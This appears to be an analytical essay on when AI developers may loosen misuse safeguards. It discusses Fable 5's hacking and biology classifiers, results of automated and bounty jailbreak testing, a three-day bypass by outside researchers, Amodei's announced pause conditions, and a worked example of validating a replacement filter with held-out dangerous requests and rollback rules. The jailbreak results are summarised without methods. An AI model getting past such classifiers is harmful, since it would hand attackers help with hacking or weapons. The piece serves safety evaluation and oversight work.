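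The safeguards had changed, but the underlying model was no less dangerous than before. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the version without Fable's restrictions, scored modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tasks.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. Anthropic explained at the launch that when they detect a request about hacking or sensitive biology, an older public model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead of Fable 5. A would-be hacker should therefore get about as much help from Fable 5 as from a model that was already available, which testers can check. Anthropic also gave the classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic says it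 made this margin larger than for earlier models and also relies on access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

SC Media reported two tests of these safeguards against hacking:

- In the first, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to carry out an offensive task, and could back up and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. It had seen no successes on more realistic ones.
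- In the second, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts for a bounty, over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two tricks that worked for particular tasks, and no universal jailbreak.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had tested the system in the form it planned to release. Even so, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards after about three days, and the Commerce Department applied export controls. Anthropic restored the model on July 1 after a 19-day suspension, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

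One new idea can beat a filter that has survived 100,000 attempts, because people who try to break filters copy each other and use the methods they know. We could conclude that the chance of a universal jailbreak per try is almost certainly below 3 in 100,000 only if the attempts were independent tries by typical attackers. Similarly, the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring the model blocks more than 99% of attempts to use Amazon's method, but this is little evidence of how well it would block the next method.

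This does not mean that Anthropic should have kept Fable 5 restricted until nobody could break it, which might never have happened. The company could withdraw the model because it ran on servers under its control. But a developer that relies on being able to reverse a release should say in advance what would make it do so. Anthropic has since introduced a five-level severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, and a scale like this makes those conditions easy to specify. For example, a company could promise to suspend access within hours of confirming a jailbreak at the top level.

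### A filter with fewer false alarms

Most loosenings are smaller than the release of a new model. Fable 5's wide margin meant that people with ordinary health questions often got an answer from the weaker model. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The biggest reductions were on topics like lab results, symptoms and schoolwork.

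Engineers could cut the filter's false alarms by 85% in two ways. They could teach it to tell a blood test from a pathogen, which needn't make anyone less safe. Or they could make it block only the requests that look most dangerous, which would also let through more of the dangerous ones. The false-alarm figure would be the same either way, so someone has to run the old and new filters on the same dangerous requests and count how many each one misses. Anthropic needs that count anyway, because it has promised to keep its protections against known biological weapons at least as robust over time.

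Outsiders can check a safety classifier's false alarms more easily than they can check what it correctly blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless academic questions to Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and counted how many the classifier blocked. It described its figures as a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Anyone with an account can repeat a test like this, but testing what the classifier correctly blocks would usually require the company's permission. The public will therefore hear more about false alarms than about correct blocks, and complaints will mostly push toward loosening.

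A developer can also loosen a safeguard partway, as Anthropic did with its hacking filters for Fable 5.1. These filters cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. But Anthropic kept a wide margin because the new model is better at hacking, and the filters still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

### What would end the November measures

Dario Amodei described four restraints in his essay of November 30, 2026. People will eventually ask of each one whether Anthropic has done enough to lift it. The conditions below come from the passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces, and from *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

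| Measure | What would end it | What the stated condition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | How much progress is enough |
| It pauses general release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers improve | How good they have to be |
| It limits its own staff's use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Whether the limits still apply |
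| It waits before using a new frontier model for research on better ones | 14 days pass | How long the experiment lasts |

The first two are easy to confuse, and CyberScoop's article treats them as one. The six weeks apply to training a model that doesn't exist yet, while the pause on releases has no date.

Anthropic decides in every case. Amodei's condition for January is that "we" are satisfied, and he and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on releases. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access", which may let them see the evidence but doesn't give them a vote. Amodei calls these measures first steps that he hopes to formalize over time.

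The wording for January at least puts the burden of proof on the case for going ahead, since a company with inconclusive evidence shouldn't be satisfied. It is less clear how firm the promise is, because Constantin reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, while CyberScoop reports only that it could.

The condition on releases is looser. Amodei wrote that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", without specifying how much they had to improve. He presumably had a threshold in mind, because he added that the classifiers were not yet "at the standard that we believe more capable models require". If Anthropic stated that standard as, say, the maximum share of automated attacks that may succeed, people could tell whether it had met the standard before ending the pause. If it didn't want attackers to know the figure, it could give it only to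 the evaluators.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on other work anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could give a better answer by checking whether the run was ready to start in November.

Lifland's group estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. It estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. On these estimates, quietly dropping the wait would remove more delay than ending the training delay in January.

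Anthropic delayed training to improve security and alignment, so in January it should be able to point to what it improved. Amodei reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

### A filter replaced in stages

Suppose a company's model gets a million biology requests a month, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter stops 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, or about 20,000, so fewer than one in 200 of its blocks is correct. Any test for something rare has a similarly low share of correct results, so this figure doesn't show that the filter is useless. OpenAI makes the same point about conversations that show signs of a crisis, comparing them to a disease so rare that even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones.

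The company has built a new filter that wrongly blocks only 0.3% of harmless requests, or about 3,000 a month. The company wants to know whether it misses more of the dangerous ones than the old filter does. Before testing, the company decides to accept at most two extra misses per 100 dangerous requests. Experts write 4,000 dangerous requests, and an outside evaluator keeps them secret so that the engineers can't tune the filter to them.

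The old filter misses 200 of the 4,000 requests and the new one misses 240. Their results differ on 200 requests, of which the new filter alone misses 120 and the old one alone misses 80. The new filter therefore misses one more request per 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. It is probably a little worse, but within the limit. If the company had used only 1,000 requests and got the same proportions, the interval would have run from 0.4 fewer misses per 100 to 2.4 more. That would have been inconclusive, and the company would have kept the old filter because the burden of proof is on loosening.

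Even within the limit, the new filter lets through about one more dangerous answer a month. So the company keeps the old filter running without letting it block anything. When the old filter would have blocked a request and the new one doesn't, the answer goes out, but another model reviews the exchange within a day and passes the worst cases to staff, who can close the account. Reviewing exchanges afterward helps because, as Anthropic has argued, meaningful help with a weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks.

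Based on the test's figures, the new filter misses three dangerous requests a month that the old one would have stopped, and stops two that the old one would have missed. If the review catches one of those three before it does any harm, the new arrangement is as safe as the old. At the unfavorable end of the interval, the review would have to catch about half. The company goes ahead because it thinks it can manage that, and because the change spares about 17,000 harmless requests a month.

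The rollout starts with 5% of accounts for a month, then moves to 25% for two months, and then to everyone. These stages are good for catching a crude fault, such as a filter that crashes on long requests. They can't reveal a small rise in misses, because 5% of accounts will send only about five dangerous requests in the first month.

To watch for that, testers send 400 new dangerous requests through the live system every week and should get about 24 answers. If they get more than 38, the old filter takes over again the same day, and nobody responsible for the product can overrule this. A filter working as expected would trip this rule in about 0.2% of weeks, while one whose miss rate had doubled would trip it in about 93%. The testers also check every route into the model separately, including the platforms for contractors. A routine like this would probably have exposed Anthropic's missing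 biology filter in the first week instead of the eleventh month.

In the second month, 51 of the 400 requests get an answer. The old filter comes back that afternoon for the 25% of accounts that had been without it, and it will wrongly block about 4,250 more requests a month while the engineers look for the cause. The old filter stays on unless they find and fix the cause, and even then they need a fresh set of 4,000 requests and a new comparison before they can try again.
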